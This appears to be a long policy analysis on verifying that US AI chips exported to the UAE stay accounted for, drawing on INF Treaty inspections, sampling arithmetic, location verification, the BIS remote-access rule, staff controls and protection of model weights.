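Supporters of the arrangement can point out that the Emirates have no good alternative to American chips. Almost all of the country's approved chip access depends on Nvidia, according to EnterpriseAM, and no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training. Chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same US approvals, so switching to them would not avoid US control.

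The expiry date makes this leverage easier to use. Officials may put off revoking a partner's approval because doing so is unfriendly, but G42's approval will lapse if they do nothing, so G42 has to persuade them to act. BIS can punish the country as well as the company. In its November rule, it threatened to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, or to restrict their imports. The UAE only recently gained its better status and presumably wants to keep it.

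The case for visibility is also reasonable. Under the old programme, an operator's twice-yearly report could miss a customer who came and left between reports. A working Common Operating Picture would show that customer at once. American companies will also have their own staff and equipment at the campus, which should make large-scale cheating harder to hide.

The UAE already lets US customs officers inspect travellers and enforce American law in Abu Dhabi, and its embassy lists this among the reasons to trust the country. A permanent American inspection post at the campus would therefore be much less new than it sounds, and it would provide better evidence than a data feed that G42 runs itself.

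Emirati oversight is a weak substitute. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser who chairs G42, also chairs Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology. An Emirati official who found a problem at G42 might have to report it to the company's chairman.

Commercial pressure could weaken the American side of these controls too. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and its MGX fund has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which build advanced AI models. An official who wanted to refuse G42 more chips would have to consider the many American companies that stood to lose. An Abu Dhabi investment company also bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million deal. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether that purchase influenced the chip approvals, though their questions don't prove that it did.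 Before the November 2026 midterm elections, they said they would investigate if they won control of Congress.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, an American think tank, told EnterpriseAM that there was "a genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the big American cloud companies. He meant this as a reason to expect the partnership to survive a change of party in Congress. The lock-in is also a reason to doubt that Washington would carry out its threats.

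Approval by company name is quick for exporters to check, and it suits a firm such as Microsoft, which BIS can fine or prosecute in the United States. However, the same approval covers a guarded hall on the campus and any other building the company uses. An inspector also cannot tell from the approval who is actually using a server.

Turning G42 into an American company would not fix this. American courts would have more power over the firm, but the same people could still have physical access to the servers. It would also damage G42's business, because the firm wants to sell computing power to governments that don't want to be subject to American law. G42 would then fall under the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" G42's pitch to those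 governments.

June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep its current status than to restructure the company, according to EnterpriseAM. That would make the renewal Washington's best chance to demand independent audits, a test of the Common Operating Picture and a right to inspect. Under the Federal Register text, the commerce secretary has only 30 days to decide on an application. That is very little time to audit even the first two buildings, so BIS would have to start inspecting before G42 applied.

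## How can the chips entering and leaving a site be verified?

If American officials started inspecting G42's data centres, they would first have to find out how many chips were there, and then make sure that none left without their knowledge. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem at two missile plants in 1988.

### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. To check that neither was building new ones, each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, according to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans inspected a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. The Soviets inspected a plant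 in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. Both teams started in July 1988, and the inspections continued until 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

This was portal monitoring, the permanent inspection of everything that passes through a site's gates. The inspectors watched the gates and the fence, but not the workshops. According to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors at Magna could inspect any vehicle carrying a missile stage, or carrying cargo that the Americans had declared to be over 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. American escorts confirmed the measurements.

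Someone had to be on duty day and night. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse who moved to Votkinsk in 1991, sat 12-hour shifts like everyone else, watching the traffic come out from a small metal building. The 30 Americans lived on about a hectare of land. They had to ask a full day ahead to leave it, and the Russians often refused.

Votkinsk was the harder plant to monitor because it also handled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Americans could not tell which missile was in a railcar by measuring the outside, so they brought in an X-ray system called CargoScan to measure the missile's second stage, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The system was late, and Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty used the delay as evidence that nobody could verify peace, according to The Moscow Times (2015).

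CargoScan was ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials objected to its X-ray safety procedures, its operating rules and the storage of its magnetic tapes. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. The two sides agreed to park it in a building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly for eight days. Then plant officials announced that the car was leaving and that others would follow without a scan.

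Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, protested that the Soviets had denied his country a treaty right. He ordered photographs and asked for the missile's canister to be opened, a fallback allowed by the treaty's inspection protocol. The Soviets opened it. Two more missile cars left that day after only a manual inspection. The US secretary of state complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. By the end of March, the Americans were scanning railcars under revised procedures, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

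An agreement on AI chips would need a fallback like Peterson's. When the agreed instrument was unavailable, he could demand a cruder and more intrusive check, so the Soviets had less to gain by blocking the instrument. The two governments could also take disputes to a joint commission. It had been meeting in Geneva since June 1988, and the two gates were among its main topics for the first 18 months, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

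Reciprocity probably helped as well. Each side's treatment of the other's inspectors was a significant issue from the first weeks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Each country built housing for the other's inspectors, and the visiting side paid for it. The two teams moved in about two weeks apart, and the Soviet inspectors had a swimming pool and a tennis court. If officials at one plant made life difficult for the inspectors there, their own country's inspectors could expect trouble at the other. The Abu Dhabi arrangement is not reciprocal, since no Emirati inspectors are due to visit data centres in Texas.

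Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the INF inspection system or in the later ones for long-range missiles. The systems detected all of the few known attempts at serious violations. This record can't be credited to the gate inspections alone, because both countries also had satellites and, presumably, spies.

### A gate for much smaller objects

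The INF inspectors at Magna could ignore any cargo much smaller than a car. An AI chip fits in a rucksack, so guards at a data centre would have to check every crate, van and bag. The INF inspectors were also mainly interested in what came out, whereas the guards would have to check in both directions, because an undeclared chip brought in gives the operator computing power that inspectors don't know about.

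In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that the declared chips stay there. They think states could start immediately, because this depends more on access than on new technology. Baker thinks inspectors could adapt methods from nuclear arms control, at a similar or lower cost than states already accept for nuclear inspections. No AI site is known to use a complete system of this kind, but the parts fit together fairly well.

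The operator first declares every chip, including spares in storage, and gives its type, serial number, server and rack. Inspectors then count them all to establish a starting point. They also compare the declaration with the building's plans and power supply. An operator that declares 80,000 chips but draws enough electricity for 100,000 would have to explain the difference.

A printed serial number identifies a chip poorly, because a thief can move the label to a dead chip. A secret digital key inside the chip is better. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. But someone with the chip in a laboratory might be able to extract the key and put it in a fake. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU (the most common type of AI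 chip) by physical quirks in its hardware instead. Their method identified up to 100 per cent of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

All hardware enters and leaves through one gate, and the other doors have alarms. The operator announces each delivery in advance. Inspectors open the crates, read the identifiers and compare them with both the supplier's dispatch list and the operator's. They need the supplier's list because if 1,000 chips left the factory and 990 arrived, the operator's records might not show the difference.

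Inside the building, inspectors put numbered seals on the racks and aim cameras at the aisles, storeroom and loading bay. Anyone with pliers can break a seal, but it is hard to replace without leaving a trace. If it is intact, the chips behind it are very likely the ones the inspectors counted. The parties should agree on who keeps the video before anyone installs the cameras, given the trouble over tapes at Votkinsk.

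Repairs complicate verification because they give the operator a legitimate reason to break seals and send hardware out. If 2 per cent of the chips fail each year, about 40 will leave every week. A technician could steal working chips by recording them as broken, so someone independent should test each chip before it leaves. The inspectors then list it as out for repair, with a return date, and give any replacement its own entry. A chip that isn't back by its return date counts as missing.

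Scrapped chips should be destroyed before they leave the site. The operator can shred them while inspectors watch and cross off each chip's identifier, much as inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy missiles under the INF Treaty.

All these records serve one simple sum:

chips on site now = last full count + arrivals − departures

Suppose the loading-bay camera fails for six hours and nobody is guarding the door. The inspectors no longer know how many chips left, so they can't calculate how many should remain. Paperwork won't help, because it wouldn't record a theft. To get a reliable total, they have to recount every chip, which at one chip a minute takes almost 1,700 hours, or about four weeks for ten inspectors. Intact seals could shorten the recount by letting inspectors skip unopened racks.

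The Americans watched a parked railcar for eight days for the same reason. If they had left it unwatched for an hour, they could no longer have relied on their earlier measurements to know what was inside.

### How many chips must an inspector check?

Between full counts, inspectors can check a random sample of the list. If f is the share of chips that are missing, each check has a chance of 1 − f of finding the chip in its place. The chance that n checks all find their chips is about (1 − f)^n. The chance of discovering at least one missing chip is therefore about:

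1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 0.1 per cent are missing, the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. For 95 per cent confidence, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the missing share.

| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Missing share | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
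|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.01% | About 26,000 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 |

The size of the site hardly matters when the sample is a small fraction of its chips, so 300 checks would work about as well for a million chips. The formula becomes inaccurate for larger fractions because inspectors don't check the same chip twice. The bottom two rows allow for this.

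Sampling is therefore much better at finding large thefts than small ones. The American limit for Chinese remote customers is roughly 750 H100 chips. If that many were missing from this site, about 400 checks would probably reveal the loss. If only 100 were missing, a monthly sample of 300 would have a 26 per cent chance of finding one. Monthly samples over a year would raise the chance to 97 per cent, but by then someone could have been using the chips elsewhere for months.

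The inspectors must choose the chips themselves and stop all movement while they work. Otherwise the operator could move chips from a rack the inspectors had already checked to one they were about to open. The formula also holds only if every check is reliable. If a check detects a fake only half the time, the inspectors need twice as many checks.

Checking a sample of chips from the operator's list can't reveal chips that the operator left off it. To find those, inspectors have to pick rooms and rack positions at random and see what is there. One discrepancy doesn't prove theft, since a clerk may have typed the wrong rack number. The inspectors should recount that rack first, then the whole hall if nobody can explain the difference.

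### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspectors can also check a chip's location over the network, using ping-based location verification. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server times the round trip. Using several servers in different places narrows down the location, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains. GPS is less suitable because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

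Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A message has to reach the chip and the reply has to come back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip answers a server in Abu Dhabi within five milliseconds, it must be within about 500 kilometres of that server. That rules out China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away, but not Iran.

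An operator can't make the signal travel faster. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, slowing the reply only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which is itself a warning sign. A stolen key is a greater danger. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location. For example, an ordinary computer in Abu Dhabi could reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

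Even a genuine reply shows only that the chip was within a certain distance at that moment, not which building it was in, who was using it or what for. A chip can't reply while it is in a crate or its data centre has lost power. The method also reveals smuggling only after it has happened, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli report on the dispute over chip tracking.

Researchers disagree about how much location verification is worth. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early IAPS paper on the idea, argued that software alone could do the job fairly cheaply in the near future. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It concludes that the checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a feasible but "non-trivial" price, but that policymakers have given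 too little attention to the shortcomings. It recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads, a single body that knows where each chip should be, and a trusted third party, certified by BIS, to run the servers.

At a site that already has a monitored gate, the remote checks would be a useful addition. They could cover every running chip every day, while inspectors checked a list of 300 chips in person.

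### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

American law may soon require some form of tracking. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

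Under the act, the Commerce Department would have to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached forbidden users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. As drafted in November, the act allowed facility inspections, company statements, and pings as evidence, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Much would depend on which of these the Commerce Department chose, because a smuggler's shell company could easily sign a false statement.

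The act would not require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. In *The Chip Security Act*, the campaign group CAIS Action Fund quotes the text on this point to answer Nvidia's complaints about back doors. A chip that turned up in the wrong country could therefore keep running. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require chips to have a valid licence to work at all, according to ynet.

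The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about his account.

Nvidia's later actions fit Foster's version better than the association's. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia says the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. The company also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the products were still there.

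A small program that the operator installs on each server reports the chips' condition to Nvidia. The delay in communication with Nvidia's servers indicates the chips' location, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. In its technical description, Nvidia markets the software as a way to find faulty, overheating or idle chips and doesn't mention smuggling. The software also runs daily cryptographic checks that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. Those checks work on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

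An operator who installed the program could presumably remove it. Nvidia has not said how it would enforce the requirement or what penalties it would impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia would also be policing its own customers, whereas CSET recommended a third party to avoid conflicts of interest.

### Chips that never reach the gate

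Smugglers already move chips in large quantities. Tom's Hardware's 2025 article *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* cites reports that Chinese companies obtained more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in three months. That year the US Justice Department was also investigating rings that had allegedly moved over $160 million of Nvidia chips to China, according to the news site Vietnam Star.

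On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with shipping papers for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español. The biggest allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation in the United States. El Español cites a Reuters report that a former Megaspeed executive helped ship at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, though nobody has yet proved that figure.

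Most of these reports give the value of the chips rather than the number. But AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, which is about $37,500 per chip. At that price, $1 billion would buy roughly 27,000 chips and $7.5 billion about 200,000. These conversions are very rough because prices vary and servers contain other expensive parts.

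Nvidia says the volume of chips smuggled into China is negligible compared with what China can make itself, according to ynet. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, concluded in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025) that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the export controls significantly. CSET says the exact volume is unknown. If investigators confirm even a large part of the Megaspeed figure, Nvidia's position will be hard to defend.

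A monitored gate in Abu Dhabi would not have caught the servers in the October case, because they were supposedly going to Malaysia and Singapore and would never have been on the campus's list. An operator could also declare 100,000 chips, keep another 20,000 in a warehouse across the country, and pass every inspection at the declared site.

Baker describes how international inspectors of civilian nuclear material made the mistake of concentrating on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the inspection system. Inspectors now also use tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspect sites, and in many countries they can investigate those sites more easily.

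Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many small sites. Chip production is easier to monitor because it involves few companies. Inspectors could record each new chip as it leaves the factory and check its location from then on. This would do little about chips that smugglers have already moved, and any treaty limit on a country's total holdings would have to start from a guess about their number.

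## How can staff, inspectors and remote users be checked?

People are harder to check than chips because a thief uses the same badge, tools and passwords as an honest colleague. Inspectors who have counted every chip at a site can still miss a technician who copies files for a foreign intelligence service, or a customer who rents the chips from another country.

### Controls on staff

Before a technician gets a badge, the operator or a government agency checks her identity, past jobs, criminal record, debts and foreign ties. This vetting finds people who already have something to hide, but not people who become disloyal later. Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance when he took a huge number of files from the US National Security Agency. Vetting is also harder at a site with staff from a dozen countries, because the agency has to rely on foreign records, some kept by the governments it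 is worried about.

A two-person rule limits the damage when vetting fails. Neither technician can open a rack or copy a file until the other has used a separate badge or password, and each must understand the job well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. If one technician in 200 would steal for money and the rota pairs them at random, both technicians would be willing to steal in about one pair in 40,000. A corrupt pair is much more likely if friends can choose to work together, or if a spy agency recruits one technician and she recruits her partner.

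Separation of roles divides a job among several people so that no one person controls every step. When a storage drive fails, for example, the technician who asks to remove it should not also approve the removal, and neither she nor the approver should be able to edit the log. Otherwise one person could report a working drive as broken, sign it out and falsify the log.

When someone leaves the job, the operator should cancel her badge and accounts immediately, change any passwords she shared, collect her devices and review what she copied in her last few weeks.

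Data-centre standards contain most of these controls in a general form. The US government's main catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, covers screening, separation of duties and exit interviews, but it leaves two-person approval optional, even in its recommended set for high-impact systems.

In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, looked for gaps in this and other common standards and concluded that they were not designed for AI training. For example, they don't adequately cover access to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved so that training can resume after a crash. An operator could therefore vet its AI researchers strictly and still let an ordinary storage administrator read a complete copy of the model.

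Another gap concerns the small controllers that let administrators remotely restart a server or change its basic software. Someone who takes over the controllers' network can affect a whole cluster, so the few people who run that network need stricter checks than the technicians in the hall. Sites can't rely on the usual monitoring tools to catch misuse by these people, because the tools may not keep up with the amount of data moving inside a training cluster.

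Outside inspectors could test the staff rules by picking 20 former employees and checking whether any of their badges worked after their last day. They would also need video from the doors, because one person can scan another's badge. US prosecutors said that a colleague scanned the badge of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, at a Google building while Ding was in China. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing the company's AI secrets.

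### One visit under managed access

Managed access lets inspectors answer an agreed question while the host hides everything else. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has detailed rules for it, because its inspectors may need to enter factories and military bases that hold unrelated secrets. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to whether a listed substance is present. It may also limit how many buildings are entered, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. A host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way.

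No AI site is known to have had a visit of this kind, but the rules would transfer well. Suppose a government suspects that an operator has installed undeclared chips in a hall of 500 racks. The two sides agree on one question, which is whether the hall contains any AI chips that the operator did not declare.

Before the inspectors enter, the hosts switch off screens, wipe whiteboards and tape over customers' names. They also cover the cables between racks, because the layout could reveal how the company trains its models. If they want to cover a whole cabinet, they have to show that it holds no AI chips, perhaps by opening it with the labels hidden. Measuring its electricity use would not be enough, since a switched-off server uses none.

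The inspectors draw 60 of the 500 rack numbers at random, and the operator's technicians open those racks. If 25 racks hold undeclared chips, the sample has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

Phones, laptops and radios stay outside. The inspectors may use torches, tape measures and a reader that checks each chip's digital signature against the declaration and shows only a green or red light. The hosts might worry that the reader secretly records other data, so the inspectors bring two identical ones. The hosts choose one for the visit and take the other apart. The reader the inspectors used never leaves the site.

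When the inspectors leave, they take a single page that both sides have signed. It gives the number of racks they opened, the number of chips that did not match and the answer to the question. Their notebooks stay at the site. If a chip did not match, the hosts photograph it, and both sides seal the photograph in a safe at the site in case of a dispute.

Inspectors who check only whether the chips in the racks have been declared would correctly report finding nothing wrong, even if those chips were training a forbidden model.

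Location affects how much the hosts have to hide. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Hosts would have to cover up far more at a data hall on an air base than at one on an industrial estate, and the inspectors would trust the result less.

### Inspectors who spy

Hosts have good reason to fear that inspectors will spy on them. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission called UNSCOM searched Iraq for forbidden weapons, mostly with experts on loan from national governments. In 1999 US officials told American newspapers that spies had worked under cover on UNSCOM's teams and that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had complained about spies for years, but it had also hidden weapons from the inspectors.

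The United Nations replaced UNSCOM with a new body that employed its inspectors directly. An AI inspectorate could also employ its inspectors directly, and could pair inspectors from different countries so that each watched the other. Pairing would also make it harder for the host to bribe one of them.

Hosts can search inspectors for hidden transmitters, but they can't stop them from remembering what they see. An inspector who visits the same site every month will learn its layout, its routines and the names of its administrators, all of which would help a hacker. Rotating inspectors reduces this risk, but new inspectors are less likely to notice that something has changed.

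### Customers who never come to the gate

A remote customer can avoid all these checks, because the guards never see the customer and the number of chips on site doesn't change. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the example of an American chip that sits legally in an overseas data centre and never moves. A customer in a restricted country rents the chip by logging in remotely, and can then upload code and data, train a model and download the weights.

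Since October 2023, companies have needed an American licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but for years BIS did not say that this included renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), countries such as Malaysia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, partly to rent them to Chinese companies.

The United States responded with the interim rule of 19 November 2026, which requires a licence to supply a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers a company based elsewhere if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries.

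TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

The 758th H100 therefore takes the data centre over the limit. With faster chips, the limit is lower.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
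| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Linked sites count together, so 400 H100s in each of two connected data centres would also exceed the limit.

This is a small amount of computing power by the standards of leading AI companies. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 758 H100s could do about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in three months, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A customer just under the limit would struggle to train a leading model but could easily run or adapt one.

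Suppliers must ask data centres how they screen customers, and that screening has to cover who owns or controls each customer. If a data centre withholds this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

The screening has to go beyond the direct customer. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers, for example, a start-up in Singapore that rents the chips to train a model for a company in Shanghai. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS.

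National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay there have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 chips in Texas without triggering the rule. American investigators could at least get a warrant for a data centre in Texas, but not for one in Malaysia.

### Screening customers in China

BIS had already imposed customer screening on some data centres inside China. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began to consider each application on its merits. The conditions are in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026):

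- The buyer must describe how it screens customers, and the exporter must pass the description to BIS.
- The exporter must list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including foreign companies with a parent there.
- Military users and companies on the American trade blacklist may not use the chips remotely, or any algorithm trained on them.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on weights trained on them to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
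- The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site.

BIS asks for much better evidence about the chips than about the customers. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer, which wants the chips, supplies the information about customers. BIS promises to check the exporter's statements routinely by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule does not require the buyer to let inspectors in.

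### Objections to the remote-access rule

Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for all of this. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law.

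BIS can reply that it is still regulating hardware. Under the November rule, an operator that switches its chips to a forbidden use has made a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. This argument is fairly convincing for a new shipment, which BIS could have refused anyway, but less convincing for chips that a Malaysian company bought legally in 2024 and has never moved.

BIS says the 2023 rule already covered any data centre where a restricted company used more than half of the computing power. It wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves, though many of them presumably thought they were obeying the law.

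Shell companies are a more practical problem. Renting through a subsidiary in Singapore doesn't formally exempt a Chinese company, because the rule depends on who the ultimate parent is. BIS had taken the same position on direct chip exports in May 2026 (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026). A Chinese laboratory could hide its involvement better by secretly funding a company owned by a friendly businessman in Singapore.

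To address this, the rule requires checks on indirect control as well as ownership, and BIS can write to suppliers to warn them about a particular customer. However, the operator will often see only the documents the customer chooses to show. BIS has also changed its position on ownership before. In November 2025, it suspended for a year a separate rule that extended its controls to affiliates of certain blacklisted companies (BIS, 2025).

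Operators complain about the work involved, and the rule is vague on some basic points. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule is unclear on whether an operator must add up the use of separate restricted customers. If twenty Chinese companies each used 40 H100s, an operator might not know whether the combined 800 was over the limit. The operator's contracts may not let it ask customers about their own clients.

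Some operators also have very little time to get a licence. A data centre that already provides a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027, not just have applied for one. The rule does not define "significant".

Few customers are big enough to need close attention, though. Even at $2 per chip per hour, renting 758 H100s costs about $13 million a year, and an operator should know who is paying a bill of that size. The operator would still have to look for large customers that had split their rentals across small accounts, for example by comparing payment details and log-in addresses. Katten advises operators to write contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit customers and cut them off.

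Commercial rules alone would probably be much looser. In November 2026 Nvidia told data centres that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that would let Chinese companies use up to 49,000, about 65 times the BIS limit.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Someone at the site may know things that are missing from the records. For example, the customer register might list a company in Singapore, while night-shift workers know that engineers in Shenzhen phone whenever a rack fails.

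Iraq shows how much one insider can reveal. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run the country's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Within weeks Iraq led inspectors to a farm full of hidden documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missiles with biological agents. Kamel went home six months later after the government promised him a pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days.

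Ordinary interviews need protection too. When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, many scientists refused to talk without a government official or a tape recorder in the room. At an AI site, inspectors should choose names from the payroll themselves, including people who have left, and see each person alone. If they talk to 30 people on every visit, the manager can't tell who disclosed a particular piece of information.

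The law protects some of these people better than others if they report dangers. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing staff who report serious dangers. It applies to employees whose job is to assess or manage those dangers. A contractor's technician who replaces drives would have to rely on more general laws.

A staff member who reported a breach would be in a weaker position in Abu Dhabi, where a foreign worker's right to stay usually depends on her job. A site agreement could guarantee her a new visa and a year's pay if she then lost her job. It should also cancel any promise in her contract to stay silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the shares of former employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

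Rewards might persuade more people to come forward. In 2025 the US senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed paying people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. Money can attract false reports, so inspectors would have to investigate a tip before relying on it. After hearing about the calls from Shenzhen, they could ask the operator to name whoever pays for those racks and check the answer against its bank records.

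## How can model weights and know-how be kept inside?

Insiders and remote customers can take a capability out of a site by copying the weights, taking the code and written methods, training an imitation on the model's answers, or remembering how the developers built it. A guarded boundary is good at stopping copied weights from leaving, but it can do almost nothing about what people remember.

Weights are easier to guard because they are so large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls them "uniquely defensible", since nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers or read it out over the phone. But the boundary protects only the copies inside it. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops.

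Know-how is far smaller than model weights, and an engineer can give away a valuable training method in a few lines of code, in a short conversation or by leaving a screen in view, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who stole two years of a rival's improvements could match its results with an eighth of the computing needed without them.

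An attacker can imitate a model without copying its weights or methods. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes distillation, in which an attacker sends a model large numbers of automated questions and trains a smaller, cheaper model on the answers. A boundary can't stop distillation at a site with outside customers, because the answers are what the customers pay for.

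### How long does a stolen copy take to leave?

A terabyte, the size of a model with a trillion one-byte weights, is 8 × 10^12 bits. The time a copy takes to leave depends on the speed of the connection:

at 10 gigabits a second: 8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds

at 10 megabits a second: 8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^7 = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

Text is far smaller. A token takes about four bytes, so a million tokens are about 4 megabytes and pass through the 10-megabit connection in about three seconds.

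| Speed of the outbound connection | Time to send a 1-terabyte copy | Text it can carry in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 27 trillion tokens |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 2.7 trillion tokens |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 27 billion tokens |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 2.7 billion tokens |
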